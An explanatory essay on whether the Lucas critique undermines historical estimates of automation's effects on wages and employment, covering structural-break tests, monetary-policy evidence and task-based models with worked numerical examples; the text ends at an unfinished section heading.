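# Does the Lucas critique undermine historical estimates of how automation affects labour?

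## What the Lucas critique says and how it reaches automation

The Lucas critique holds that relations estimated from past data can change when the policy or environment that people respond to changes, which makes them a poor basis for economic forecasts. The American economist Robert Lucas gave the argument its standard form in 1976, aiming it at the large statistical models that governments then used to compare tax and monetary policies. Ljungqvist (2018), in the dictionary entry *Lucas Critique*, gives the Phillips curve as the classic case, in which economists wrongly took a past relation between inflation and unemployment for a trade-off that policymakers could exploit.

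Forecasts of how AI will affect work rely heavily on estimates from older machines. Economists have estimated how industrial robots affected wages and employment in the places that installed them, how computers affected clerical jobs, and how long displaced workers took to find other work. Forecasters use these estimates because there are only about four years of evidence on AI systems that draft contracts and write software. Whether this is justified depends on what kind of quantity each estimate measures and on what exactly AI changes.

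### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, began with the framework that the forecasters of his day shared. The state of the economy next period (y) depends on its state now, on outside influences such as tax rates (x), on random shocks (ε), and on a set of fixed numbers (θ) that the statistician estimates:

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

To evaluate a policy, the forecaster puts a different path of x into the equation and calculates the new path of y. This works only if θ stays the same when x changes. Lucas objected that θ summarizes forward-looking decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest. A household deciding how much of this year's pay to spend needs some view of next year's pay, which it bases on past patterns in pay. If those patterns change, a sensible household changes its spending rule, and the θ that a statistician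 would estimate changes too. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

His easiest example concerns consumption. Suppose households spend a fraction k of their "permanent income", meaning the steady yearly income worth as much as the stream they expect to receive. In the past, some changes in income were lasting and others temporary, and a household that got a raise could not tell which kind it was. Its best estimate of permanent income was an average of its income over recent years, with the weight multiplied by λ, a number less than 1, for each year further back. A statistician who regresses spending on current and past income will recover this averaging rule, and the equation will fit well.

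Lucas worked in symbols, so the values here are illustrative: k = 0.9, λ = 0.6, and β = 0.95 for the factor by which households discount next year's money. If the government cuts taxes by $1,000 a year and everyone understands that the cut is permanent, permanent income rises by $1,000 and spending rises by $900 at once. The regression instead predicts a rise of k(1 − βλ) × $1,000, or $387, in the first year, $592 in the second and $715 in the third, gradually approaching $900. If everyone understands that the cut will last only one year, permanent income rises by (1 − β) × $1,000, or $50, and spending that year rises by $45. The regression again predicts $387 for that year, because the equation has no term that separates the two cuts. The coefficient was measured correctly for the old mixture of lasting and temporary changes in income, but neither tax cut is a draw from that mixture.

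The American tax rebates of 2008 provide a rough check on Lucas's reasoning. Taylor (2013), in a set of lecture slides titled *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, regressed consumer spending from January 2000 to October 2008 on the rebates and on other disposable income. A dollar of other income was associated with about 21 cents of extra spending in the same month, and a dollar of rebate with about 5 cents, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding the price of oil narrows the gap to 19 cents against 8. This is weak evidence because it comes from one episode in the middle of a financial crisis, but the gap is in the direction that Lucas's reasoning predicts.

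For firms, the error runs in the opposite direction. An investment tax credit that firms expect to end gives them a reason to buy equipment now. The leading estimates of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one moves firms' desired capital about 4.5 times as much as their method implies, and that a frequent but always short-lived credit moves it about seven times as much. So when a measure is temporary, the old equations overstate how much households will respond and understate how much firms will. Economists could not have worked out the direction of the error from the equations alone; they needed a model of what households and firms were trying to achieve.

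Lucas accepted the forecasters' record at predicting the next few quarters. They re-estimated their equations often and adjusted them towards recent data, and he expected their short-term forecasts to improve. He also thought economists could forecast the effects of a new policy if the authorities adopted a stable rule and people understood it, because economists could then work out how people's decisions would adapt. But if policy changes followed no pattern that people could discern, he thought no model, present or future, could predict the response. This second case is a concern for AI, because nobody has announced a rule for its progress and the people who must plan around it have very different views of where it is going.

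### Invariance, and how much structure a question needs

The $387 in the example is a reduced-form estimate, a measured relation between a cause and an outcome that does not separate the behaviour and technology producing it. The numbers k and β are structural parameters, which describe preferences or technology and are supposed to stay fixed when the environment changes. The weight λ is not structural, even though it looks like a fact about households, because it changes with how variable lasting and temporary income changes have been.

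A parameter is invariant if it keeps the same value under a specified change. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that the founders of econometrics called a relation structural when it was invariant to a particular class of interventions, and trusted it for forecasts within that class. In this older usage, it makes little sense to ask whether an elasticity is structural without specifying the interventions. If an elasticity stayed the same when personal computers arrived, that is evidence that it is invariant to that change, but not necessarily to the arrival of other technologies.

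The idea is older than Lucas. Haavelmo (1944) illustrated it with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. On a flat, dry road, a driver can establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and can use it to control the speed. But the relation holds only while every working part of the car stays the same. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little "autonomy". The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. He called a relation derived by combining several others "confluent", and pointed out that it can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines.

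Haavelmo also gave a banking example that came close to Lucas's point three decades earlier. Suppose that a bank rate above its normal level makes prices fall, and that banks protect themselves by raising their rate whenever they lend more than they take in as savings. Data from such a period will show prices and interest rates rising together. An official who read this as the effect of interest rates on prices would get the sign wrong, because the pattern depends on the banks' habit and disappears if they drop it. Haavelmo added that no statistical procedure can identify which relation is autonomous. Finding it requires knowledge of how the system works, and he called this an art.

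Jacob Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission, the research group where much of this theory took shape, showed in 1953 that forecasting a policy's effects doesn't require a complete model of the economy. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, sets out the reasoning. If a policy has been in force before and circumstances are otherwise comparable, the forecaster can look up what happened. For a tax that nobody has levied, the forecaster needs the demand and supply curves and a link between the new tax and something that has varied in the past. Marschak's link was that a sales tax reaches the buyer as a higher price, and prices have varied before. A narrow question may need only one part of the structure. For example, the demand curve is enough to find how an imposed price change affects consumers.

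Some questions about AI can likewise be answered with little information. To predict whether cheaper legal drafting will raise total spending on it, we need only the price elasticity of demand and can ignore how law firms divide up their work. We need much more information to predict what will happen to the wages of junior lawyers.

### Three ways a past estimate can fail

The Lucas critique reaches automation even though a new technology is not a policy. Lucas's argument concerns any series that matters to the decision maker, which would include the price of machines and the wage in an occupation, and Heckman notes that policy is only one possible source of changes in such a series. The critique reaches automation by one route out of three, and the other two don't involve expectations.

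Lucas's own argument is about expectations. A student might avoid a field because she expects AI to take it over, or a firm might leave a junior post empty because it expects next year's system to do the work. Either decision changes employment before any machine has performed the task. An estimate from the robot era will miss this effect because students and firms had different expectations then. This could happen even if AI were technically identical to a robot.

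The technology of production may change independently of anyone's beliefs. If a machine that used to need an operator no longer needs one, the relation between capital and employment changes, even if no firm or worker ever looked ahead. Economists call a change in the parameters of a statistical relation at some date a structural break, whatever its cause, and here the cause is engineering. Lucas set this kind of change aside. He remarked in a footnote that parameters also drift for reasons other than the one he was describing, and gave the example of technological change shifting the production function. The most obvious worry about AI is therefore separate from the critique as Lucas stated it. Heckman thought the evidence that policy shifts had moved the parameters of macroeconomic models was mixed at best, but he had no doubt that the supply shocks of the 1970s had upset them.

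AI may still lie outside the range of past data. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is the effect it would have if it varied, from its factual influence in a given set of observations. If a factor hardly varies, it will appear not to matter, and researchers will drop it from their equations and later be puzzled when the relationship appears to break. The cost of getting a machine to perform open-ended mental work is such a factor. It was prohibitive throughout the period that the automation studies cover, so they contain almost no information about what happens when it falls. Marschak could forecast beyond his data because he assumed that demand and supply were straight lines. Without such an assumption, past variation has to cover the range of the forecast.

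Strictly, the Lucas critique covers only the failure that comes from changed expectations. People often use the name for all three failures, but each needs a different remedy. When expectations change, a forecaster can model what firms and workers believe and keep the parameters for preferences and technology. If the technology has changed, somebody has to measure it afresh. When the new case lies outside the range of the data, the forecaster needs a way to get from old variation to new, as Marschak had. Heckman describes one for the parallel problem of forecasting demand for a product that nobody has yet bought, which is to treat it as a new bundle of characteristics that older products already had. Task-based models, in which production consists of tasks done by labour or capital, take a similar approach when they represent AI by the list of tasks it takes over. This approach works if taking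 over a task has the same consequences whichever machine does it.

In practice it can be hard to tell whether the technology has changed or the economy has moved to an unfamiliar part of the old technology's curve. The existing data would look the same whether that curve bends sharply just beyond the last observation or is about to be replaced.

### The estimates at stake

Forecasters mainly borrow four kinds of number. One is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. It determines how far firms replace people when machines get cheaper. It is the most plausibly structural of the four, since it is meant to describe technology. But economists measured it when capital meant lathes and desktop computers, so a change in technology could make their estimates out of date, and the estimates are also limited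 by the data behind them.

Displacement coefficients record how much employment or wages fell in a place or an occupation for each unit of automation. They are reduced-form because they measure the net effect of jobs lost to machines and jobs created by cheaper production, under the local conditions of the time. A case from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that works on wages and unions, shows how much those conditions can matter. In the mid-2010s, many American employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. The software hurt those applicants, but as overall unemployment fell over the following years, long-term unemployment fell even faster. A coefficient for the harm done by hiring software, measured in 2014, would mostly have reflected the slack labour market.

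Another estimate is the speed of adjustment, meaning how quickly firms adopt a technology and how quickly workers move. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites the electrification of factories, which took more than forty years because the floors had to be redesigned. Adoption is an investment decision, so its speed is the estimate most exposed to Lucas's own mechanism. As in his tax-credit calculation, a firm that expects equipment to be cheaper next year faces a higher real cost of buying it today, so expecting rapid progress can delay adoption. Fear that a rival will adopt first can speed it up. The electrification record does not show how strong either effect will be for a new technology.

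The last is the rate at which new kinds of work appear. Tawil gives the usual figure that six in ten of the jobs people held in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This figure has very little autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, because it depends on what people wanted to buy, how many of them went to college, and the fact that usually only a human could do a new task. AI calls the last of these conditions into question.

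### Whether the past is a guide, and whether it is a comfort

The Economic Policy Institute argues for continuity by denying that technology caused workers' past losses. It says that technology appears in the statistics as productivity growth, and that faster productivity growth has not historically gone with higher unemployment or more inequality. Its best example is the late 1990s, when the internet arrived, productivity accelerated, unemployment fell very low and most workers' pay rose. The Institute attributes the decades when workers did badly to weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and long spells of high unemployment, all of which gave employers too much power over pay. It expects AI to pose no direct threat to wages and employment, but admits that it could be wrong.

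The report also identifies a weakness in the older estimates. Economists can observe the relative wages and relative numbers of graduates and non-graduates, but they have to infer the shift in demand that computers supposedly caused, and they do so by assuming competitive labour markets. If employers set wages, part of what the literature attributes to computers is due to the decline of unions. The institute's own reassurance is weakened too, because by its account the benign record of the 1990s depended on policy keeping unemployment low. The link between productivity and good outcomes is therefore reliable only while conditions such as that policy stay in place.

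Those who expect a break from historical patterns base their case mostly on the technology. Tawil reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, contrasts AI with earlier technologies, which improved over decades, hit particular sectors and left people an obvious role, such as feeding or minding the machine. In his view, AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and keeps improving where it was weak. He thinks it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Anton Korinek goes further and considers it possible that labour becomes optional for the economy. Both are claims that the speed of adjustment and the rate of new-task creation will leave their historical range, and both extrapolate from the recent trend in what AI systems can do.

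Others accept much of the engineering but dispute the economics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because organizations change slowly, which a forecaster can check. The labour economist David Autor thinks AI could restore middle-skill work, but calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. The investor Marc Andreessen writes that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He cites the historical record and argues that higher productivity lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates jobs. For this to continue, people's wants must keep growing as prices fall, and much of the new spending must go to things that people still make or do. Where the spending goes depends on what machines can do, and Tawil reports that the alarmed expect much of it to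 pay for further automation.

Furman (2019), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation …*, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that a repeat of the past would be good news. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, accepts that centuries of experience are evidence against mass unemployability, and that about 95 percent of Americans who want a job at any given time can find one. He worries about the terms on which they find it. In 1975 full-time workers with only a high school degree earned over 70 percent of what college graduates earned, and by 2016 they earned just over 50 percent. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share in work or looking for it fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. Furman does not attribute all of this to automation. Globalization probably contributed, and participation fell more steeply in the United States than in almost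 every other advanced economy, which suggests that institutions also played a part.

Furman also expected the pattern of harm to continue, with AI mainly affecting the low-paid, and this part of his chapter has held up poorly. He cited estimates that put 83 percent of occupations paying under $20 an hour at risk, against 4 percent of those paying over $40. Tawil's list of people who will soon face competition includes software engineers, lawyers, consultants and financial analysts. Furman's larger point doesn't depend on who is harmed. Economists are confident that displaced workers find new jobs in the long run, but he warns that the short run can last for decades. If the historical trend continued, labour force participation among prime-age men would keep falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year.

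## Tests of the critique in macroeconomic data

Lucas showed that a reduced-form relation can shift when policy changes, but not how far it will shift. The best evidence on the size of these shifts comes from monetary policy, because the United States has decades of quarterly data and its central bank, the Federal Reserve, has changed its behaviour at known dates. The relations that Lucas distrusted often seemed to remain stable, while some of the models that economists built to replace them did not. But many of the tests were too weak to distinguish a stable relation from an unstable one.

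### The Phillips curve and its rival explanations

Until the late 1960s, American inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. In the 1970s both rose. Inflation reached 12 percent at the end of 1974 and more than 14 percent in early 1980, and unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975. Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that the models of the late 1960s had predicted that 4 percent inflation would keep unemployment at 4 percent, but that the inflationary policies of the 1970s had brought the highest unemployment since the 1930s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". The explanation that became widely accepted was that people had come to expect inflation and took it into account, so the trade-off between inflation and unemployment disappeared.

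*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) collects the replies of the Keynesian economists whose models Lucas attacked. Most of them accepted his logic but denied that it explained the 1970s. Alan Blinder pointed out that inflation had risen and that its correlation with unemployment had changed. Lucas's followers assumed that governments had deliberately chosen higher inflation and that this choice had changed the correlation, whereas Blinder thought the cause was mostly supply shocks. Adding oil prices to the equation relating inflation to unemployment improved its fit, and he found no evidence that the lag coefficients had shifted, as they should have if people had started forming their expectations differently.

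Lawrence Klein made a similar case with the Wharton model, a large statistical model of the American economy that he had helped build. The model produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment when he simulated a fiscal stimulus, but both rose when he simulated a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein used another large model to rank six shocks and found that energy had contributed most to both inflation and unemployment, and fiscal policy least.

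These replies are weaker because they came after the event. The Wharton model had underestimated inflation until its builders added the energy and farm sectors in the mid-1970s. Klein explained that economists had overlooked oil because it was a tiny share of national output. Oil fits Haavelmo's description of a factor with a large potential influence that had barely varied. So the most famous failure attributed to the Lucas critique may have occurred largely because an important price moved outside its past range. That failure could have happened even if nobody had changed how they formed expectations, though such changes may also have contributed. Stanley Fischer complained in 1983 that economists had accepted the critique without detailed evidence that it mattered in practice, although he thought its general point was correct.

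### How economists test for a break

Suppose an economist suspects that an equation changed in the autumn of 1979. She fits it once to the whole period and then separately to the years before and after, and compares the sums of squared errors (RSS). Two sets of coefficients always fit at least as well as one, so she needs to know whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. For an equation with k coefficients and T observations, the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, uses the ratio

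F = [ (RSS_whole − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k ] ÷ [ (RSS_before + RSS_after) / (T − 2k) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's equation has four coefficients and that splitting a sample of 120 quarters lowers the sum of squared errors from 110 to 100. The F statistic is then 2.8. If the coefficients were stable, F would exceed about 2.45 only one time in twenty, so she rejects stability. With the same improvement in a sample of 40 quarters, F is only 0.8, and she cannot reject it. The number of observations after the break is especially important because the new coefficients are estimated from them alone. If there are only a few, the margins of error are so wide that the old values remain plausible even after a large change.

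If she doesn't know the date, she can calculate a statistic of this kind for every candidate date and take the largest. The largest of many statistics will often be big by chance, so she has to compare it with a higher threshold. She also has to ignore dates near either end of the sample, where one of the two periods would be too short to estimate the model.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the break dates that minimize the total squared errors across all segments, then tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) applied it to American data from 1960 to 2005 and found one break in each of three equations: the Fed's interest-rate rule (third quarter of 1980), inflation (second quarter of 1981) and output (second quarter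 of 1983). They required each segment to cover at least 15 percent of the sample, or nearly seven years. Under the same requirement, the shortest segment allowed in quarterly data from 1960 to late 2026 would be ten years, so the procedure could not date a break to 2022, however large.

### Testing the remedy

Lucas's followers wanted to rebuild macroeconomics on structural parameters, which they called "deep", and to model expectations explicitly. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether such models were more stable. They compared small models of the American economy between 1966 and 1997, each with equations for inflation and output and a rule for how the Fed sets interest rates. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on past values. In the forward-looking models, which economists had derived from the decisions of optimizing households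 and firms, they depend on what people rationally expect for the next quarter.

Lucas's argument implies that the backward-looking model should break when the Fed changes its behaviour. Estrella and Fuhrer looked at three dates: October 1979, when the Fed under Paul Volcker changed its operating procedures; 1982, when it returned to procedures like the earlier ones; and 1987, when Alan Greenspan took over. The first change was clearly important. An interest-rate rule fitted to the years before October 1979 had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. There was little statistical evidence that the rule changed in 1982 or 1987.

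The backward-looking and forward-looking models gave similar results when their inflation and output equations were tested one at a time, but very different results when the equations were tested jointly. For the backward-looking model, the probability that chance alone would produce differences between subsamples as large as those observed was between 19 and 66 percent, depending on where the sample was split. For the simple forward-looking model, the probability was less than one in ten million. A more elaborate version, in which shocks persist from quarter to quarter, did better, but its probabilities were all below 5 percent.

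This result is weaker evidence against Lucas than it appears. The simple forward-looking model failed only because its constant terms shifted, and it described the economy very badly even in the years used to estimate it, when its predictions of inflation were negatively correlated with actual inflation. Estrella and Fuhrer also rejected the stability of the backward-looking model when they let the data choose the break date, though much less decisively. When they also tested the Fed's rule, they rejected the stability of every model. I would conclude only that a poor description of the economy can be unstable even when it starts from preferences and technology, not that reduced forms are safer in general.

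### How far the old relations should have moved

It was puzzling that the backward-looking equations had stayed stable, because the Fed's behaviour had clearly changed. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, investigated this by simulating economies in which the critique holds by construction. Households and firms in these economies look ahead, know the Fed's rule and adjust at once when it changes. Halfway through each simulation he switched the rule, using three pairs of before-and-after rules based on estimates of the Fed's actual behaviour. He then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data and used a Chow test to check whether their coefficients changed at the date of the switch.

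He ran 5,000 simulations for each combination of rules and degree of foresight, with 120 quarters on each side of the switch. If nothing had changed, the test would have rejected stability about 5 percent of the time by chance. With the switch, the median rejection rate was 6 percent and the highest was 15.8 percent.

The size of a Lucas effect depends on how far policy moves and how sensitive the coefficients are to policy. In these simulations the sensitivity was low, largely because output responded only weakly to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, the highest rejection rate rose to 45 percent. He also left out changes in the Fed's inflation target, which would have shifted the constant terms.

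He judged that the coefficients themselves moved little, which is fair for most of them. One exception that matters to a central bank is the estimated effect of interest rates on output. In the version with strong but still plausible foresight, it averaged 0.03 under one rule and 0.10 under another. A central bank using the first figure would think its main tool less than a third as powerful as the second figure implies. The Chow test rarely detected such differences because the margin of error in a single sample was about as large as the difference itself.

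Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had already argued that weak tests could explain the lack of evidence for the critique. He found that the critique mattered quantitatively in a real-business-cycle model, in which fluctuations come mainly from shocks to productivity, but that the usual test could not detect it in small samples. That test, for "super-exogeneity", checks whether an equation for private behaviour stays the same while the equation for policy shifts. Rudebusch objected that models of this type reproduce the economy's movements poorly and that Lindé had studied very simple equations for consumption and money demand. This objection casts doubt on Lindé's estimate of the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that the test is reliable.

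Lubik and Surico showed that the Chow test can miss a break in an equation because it assumes the errors are equally variable before and after, whereas American inflation and output became much less variable in the 1980s. They simulated a Fed that moves from a weak to a strong response to inflation, with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after. The ordinary test detected the change in the inflation equation in 9 percent of samples, and a version that corrects for the drop in error variability detected it in 45 percent. With 150 quarters on each side, the figures were 19 and 78 percent. On actual American data, the ordinary test found no break in inflation or output, while a corrected test found breaks in both.

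Their result depends partly on an assumption that the Fed's early rule was too weak to pin down people's expectations. With a milder change of rule, the detection rates were 10 and 23 percent. Still, the result undermines much of the earlier evidence for stability, because repeated failures to detect a shift are weak evidence that none occurred if a test would detect a real one only one time in ten. That earlier evidence includes *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique*, a quantitative review from 2000, which concluded that support for the critique vanishes once one discounts models with questionable specifications.

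### Drift in structural parameters

Central banks now use models that build up the whole economy from the decisions of households and firms. Many of these models include a parameter for price stickiness, the probability that a firm cannot reconsider its price in a given quarter. Economists treat this parameter as structural. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested that assumption by letting parameters drift over time in a model of the American economy estimated on quarterly data from 1955 to 2000.

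"How Structural Are Structural Parameters?" by Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that firms went a long time between price reviews in the late 1950s, that the interval shrank as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and that it lengthened again as inflation fell. This makes sense, since an outdated price costs a firm more when other prices are rising quickly. But it means that the parameter for how often firms review prices summarizes a decision that firms revise when conditions change, which was Lucas's complaint about the old consumption equations. The paper concludes that structural parameters are less structural "than we often claim."

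Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, doubted that the paper had shown this. It let only one parameter, or one small group, drift at a time and held the Fed's rule fixed when studying price stickiness. If the Fed's rule had changed instead, the stickiness parameter may have drifted to compensate. Cogley and Argia Sbordone had found that a model with constant stickiness fitted well once they let trend inflation vary. Its inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a flexible statistical model, and it implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months in data on individual prices.

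Whether price stickiness is structural therefore remains unsettled. Cogley also explained why no model is structural by design alone. If a model leaves out something important, its estimates are biased, and the bias can change when policy does. The estimated preferences and technology will then appear to shift even if the true ones have not.

### What carries over to automation

A forecaster who rejects a coefficient estimated from the robot era because AI has changed people's expectations needs to show how much those expectations have changed and how strongly the coefficient depends on them. If firms now expect machines to improve much faster but can't reorganize any sooner, their investment may barely change, and an estimate of the speed of adoption could still hold. The monetary evidence gives this possibility some support, since even a real change in policy may have only a modest effect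 on a reduced form.

The elasticity of substitution needs the same scrutiny, even though it describes technology. Most macroeconomic models hold constant a closely related number, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez call this untenable when people develop technology on purpose, because a change in relative input prices gives inventors a reason to develop different machines, which may change the number. An elasticity measured while wages were rising and software could do only routine work may thus partly reflect what was profitable to invent at the time.

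The comparison with monetary policy is weaker the more AI differs from earlier technologies. Monetary regimes recur, so economists can compare several changes of the same kind. The Fed tightened, relaxed, and in 1982 returned to procedures like those it had used before 1979. A new general technology may arrive once and stay, and the few earlier ones, such as electricity, differ from it in many ways. Estrella and Fuhrer, and separately Rudebusch, cautioned that their findings might not hold for policy shifts unlike those already seen.

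In his simulations, Rudebusch changed only the Fed's rule and kept the equations for how firms and households behave the same before and after the switch. The small effects he found are therefore evidence about expectations and do not show how far an estimate would move if the technology of production also changed.

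## What task-based theory says should stay constant

Economists use task-based models to study what happens when machines become able to do new kinds of work. These models split a past estimate into parts that describe what machines can do and parts that depend on wages, the supply of capital or competition at the time. A forecaster can then ask whether AI would change each part.

### Tasks and the threshold between machines and people

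In an early model of this kind, published by Joseph Zeira in 1998, innovations move production from labour to capital one product line at a time. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) added the creation of new tasks, and much later work starts from their version.

Task-based models place all the tasks an economy performs on a line from 0 to 1, with those best suited to machines at the low end. Capital does every task below a threshold, I, and people do the rest. Within a task, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes. A welding robot and a welder make the same weld, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. Across tasks they are imperfect substitutes, because extra welding can't fully replace the work of designing and selling a car. Automation raises I when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before, and do them more cheaply.

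A rise in I has two opposing effects on wages. The displacement effect lowers labour demand because capital takes over tks that workers did, leaving the same number of people to work in fewer tasks. The productivity effect raises labour demand because cheaper production increases output and spending, including spending on the tasks that people still do.

New tasks for people to do can also appear, and the resulting rise in labour demand is called the reinstatement effect. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attributed three decades of slow employment growth in the United States to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

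Many new machines don't move the threshold between tasks done by machines and tasks done by workers. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter on the theory, gives the example of a better drill, which makes a worker faster only at drilling. If the economy needs roughly fixed proportions of drilling and other tasks, the extra drilling lowers the price of drilling, and most of the benefit goes to workers in other tasks. Better capital in tasks that machines already do, such as a faster inventory system, raises wages without displacing anyone. An AI system that helps a programmer write code could therefore have very different effects from one that does the programming, even if both raise productivity by the same amount.

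Any single coefficient for "computers" or "technology" is hard to reuse because it reflects the mixture of changes in the period studied. Computers automated some tasks, sped up others and led to new ones. Lucas's consumption equation failed on tax cuts for the same reason. If AI automates more tasks and creates fewer new ones than computers did, the old coefficient will predict wages that are too high, even if each kind of change has the same effect as before.

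### One model, opposite wage effects

A worked example shows how the wage effect of automation can change sign while the model stays the same. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so that each task keeps its share of total spending when its price changes. If all tasks carry equal weight, capital earns a share I of income and labour earns 1 − I. Output (Y) depends on capital (K), labour (L) and a productivity term (A):

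Y = A × (K / I)^I × (L / (1 − I))^(1 − I)

The wage (W) is labour's share of output divided by the number of workers:

W = (1 − I) × Y / L

Let labour's share start at 0.6, which puts I at 0.4, and suppose that machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks. People used to do 60 percent of tasks and now do 55 percent, so they lose about one-twelfth of their work. The displacement effect is −0.05/0.6, or about −8.3 percent. The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are. If s is the logarithm of the old cost of these tasks divided by the new cost, output rises by 0.05 × s when the amounts of capital and labour are fixed. The change in the log wage, which is close to a percentage when it is small, is then:

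change in log wage = (0.05 × s) − (0.05 / 0.6)

If the machines are only slightly cheaper, with s = 0.10, wages fall by about 7.8 percent. If they do the tasks at a tenth of the old cost, s is 2.3 and wages rise by about 3.2 percent. Wages break even when the machines cost a little less than a fifth as much as the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies with small savings "so-so" automation. These are the worst for workers because they displace as many people as better machines do but generate little extra demand.

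These figures assume that the economy has a fixed amount of capital, which firms must spread over more tasks. Suppose instead that firms can buy as much capital as they want at an unchanged price. Competition keeps the price of output equal to its cost, and the price of capital is fixed, so the saving has to go to workers. Labour makes up 60 percent of costs, so wages rise by (0.05 × s)/0.6. That is about 0.8 percent for the slightly cheaper machines and 19 percent for the tenfold improvement. For wages to rise this much, the capital stock must grow by about 24 percent in the first case and about half in the second, which could take years.

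So automating the same 5 percent of tasks can lower wages by 7.8 percent or raise them by 19 percent. A regression of wages on automation in a period of mediocre machines and scarce capital would give a coefficient with the opposite sign to one from a period of excellent machines and plentiful capital, even if preferences and the production structure were the same in both. The wage coefficient is what Haavelmo called confluent, since it combines the number of automated tasks with the cost saving and the supply of capital. Even within one period, a study of the first two years might find that wages fell, while a study of the following twenty might find that they rose.

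Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 55 percent in all four cases. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) derives a more general version of this result for firms and industries that adopt the technology. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks differs from 1, the cost saving also affects the labour share, because the automated tasks now make up a different share of total cost. But displacement always outweighs this effect, so the adopter's labour share falls relative to those of its rivals. The direction of the effect on the whole economy's labour share is harder to determine, because wages change and business moves between firms. Still, the adopter's labour share is a better candidate for a stable relation than the wage.

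Comparisons between groups of workers also hold up better than estimates of the overall effect. In the example's setting, if one group loses tasks and another loses none, both benefit equally from higher output, so the gap between their wages depends only on displacement, whatever the machines cost. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated such gaps for 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups. The comparison can't show whether its wages fell in absolute terms, because the productivity effect reaches everyone and is absorbed by the regression's constant. Economists call this economy-wide effect the missing intercept, and forecasters need to estimate it separately to know whether AI will make workers poorer.

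Comparisons between firms can be more misleading, because employment can rise at a firm that automates even when automation harms workers overall. Suppose one firm automates 5 percent of its tasks and halves their cost, and its sales rise by 5 percent for each 1 percent cut in its price. By Restrepo's formula, its employment rises by about 5.5 percent relative to rivals, because it takes customers from them. But if the whole economy automates the same tasks with the same cost saving and capital is fixed, wages fall by about 4.9 percent.

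### Moving between tasks

The example treats all workers as identical. In reality, workers differ, and those who lose tasks to machines compete for other workers' tasks, which spreads some of the loss to people whose own tasks haven't been automated. Acemoglu and colleagues summarize this in a "propagation matrix", a table showing how much a fall in demand for one group lowers every other group's wage. For example, displaced clerks bear most of the loss unless they can easily become sales assistants, in which case both groups share it.

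Restrepo shows that any automation that saves money raises average wages if capital is plentiful and markets are competitive, an argument he traces to Herbert Simon in 1965. A group of workers can still lose in absolute terms, but only if its members find it hard to move and the saving is small. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) add that workers can shift their time to other tasks within the same occupation, which can soften or reverse the loss when automation is narrow.

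Past data on these movements are useful only while displaced workers can still move to the same kinds of work. A clerk displaced in the 1990s could move to work that computers couldn't do. The entries of the propagation matrix depend on which tasks people still compete for, so if AI takes over tasks in many occupations at once, those entries may change along with the demand for each group. The usual formulas also apply only to small changes. In the example, if machines took over 30 percent of all tasks instead of 5 percent, the small-change formula would show displacement lowering wages by 39 percent, but the exact figure is 50 percent.

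The theory also assumes competitive markets, in which no employer can hold wages down and no worker is paid above the going rate. If employers can hold wages down, as the Economic Policy Institute argues they often can, part of the productivity effect may go to profits. The size of the productivity effect would then depend on institutions as well as on machines.

### The elasticity of substitution as an outcome

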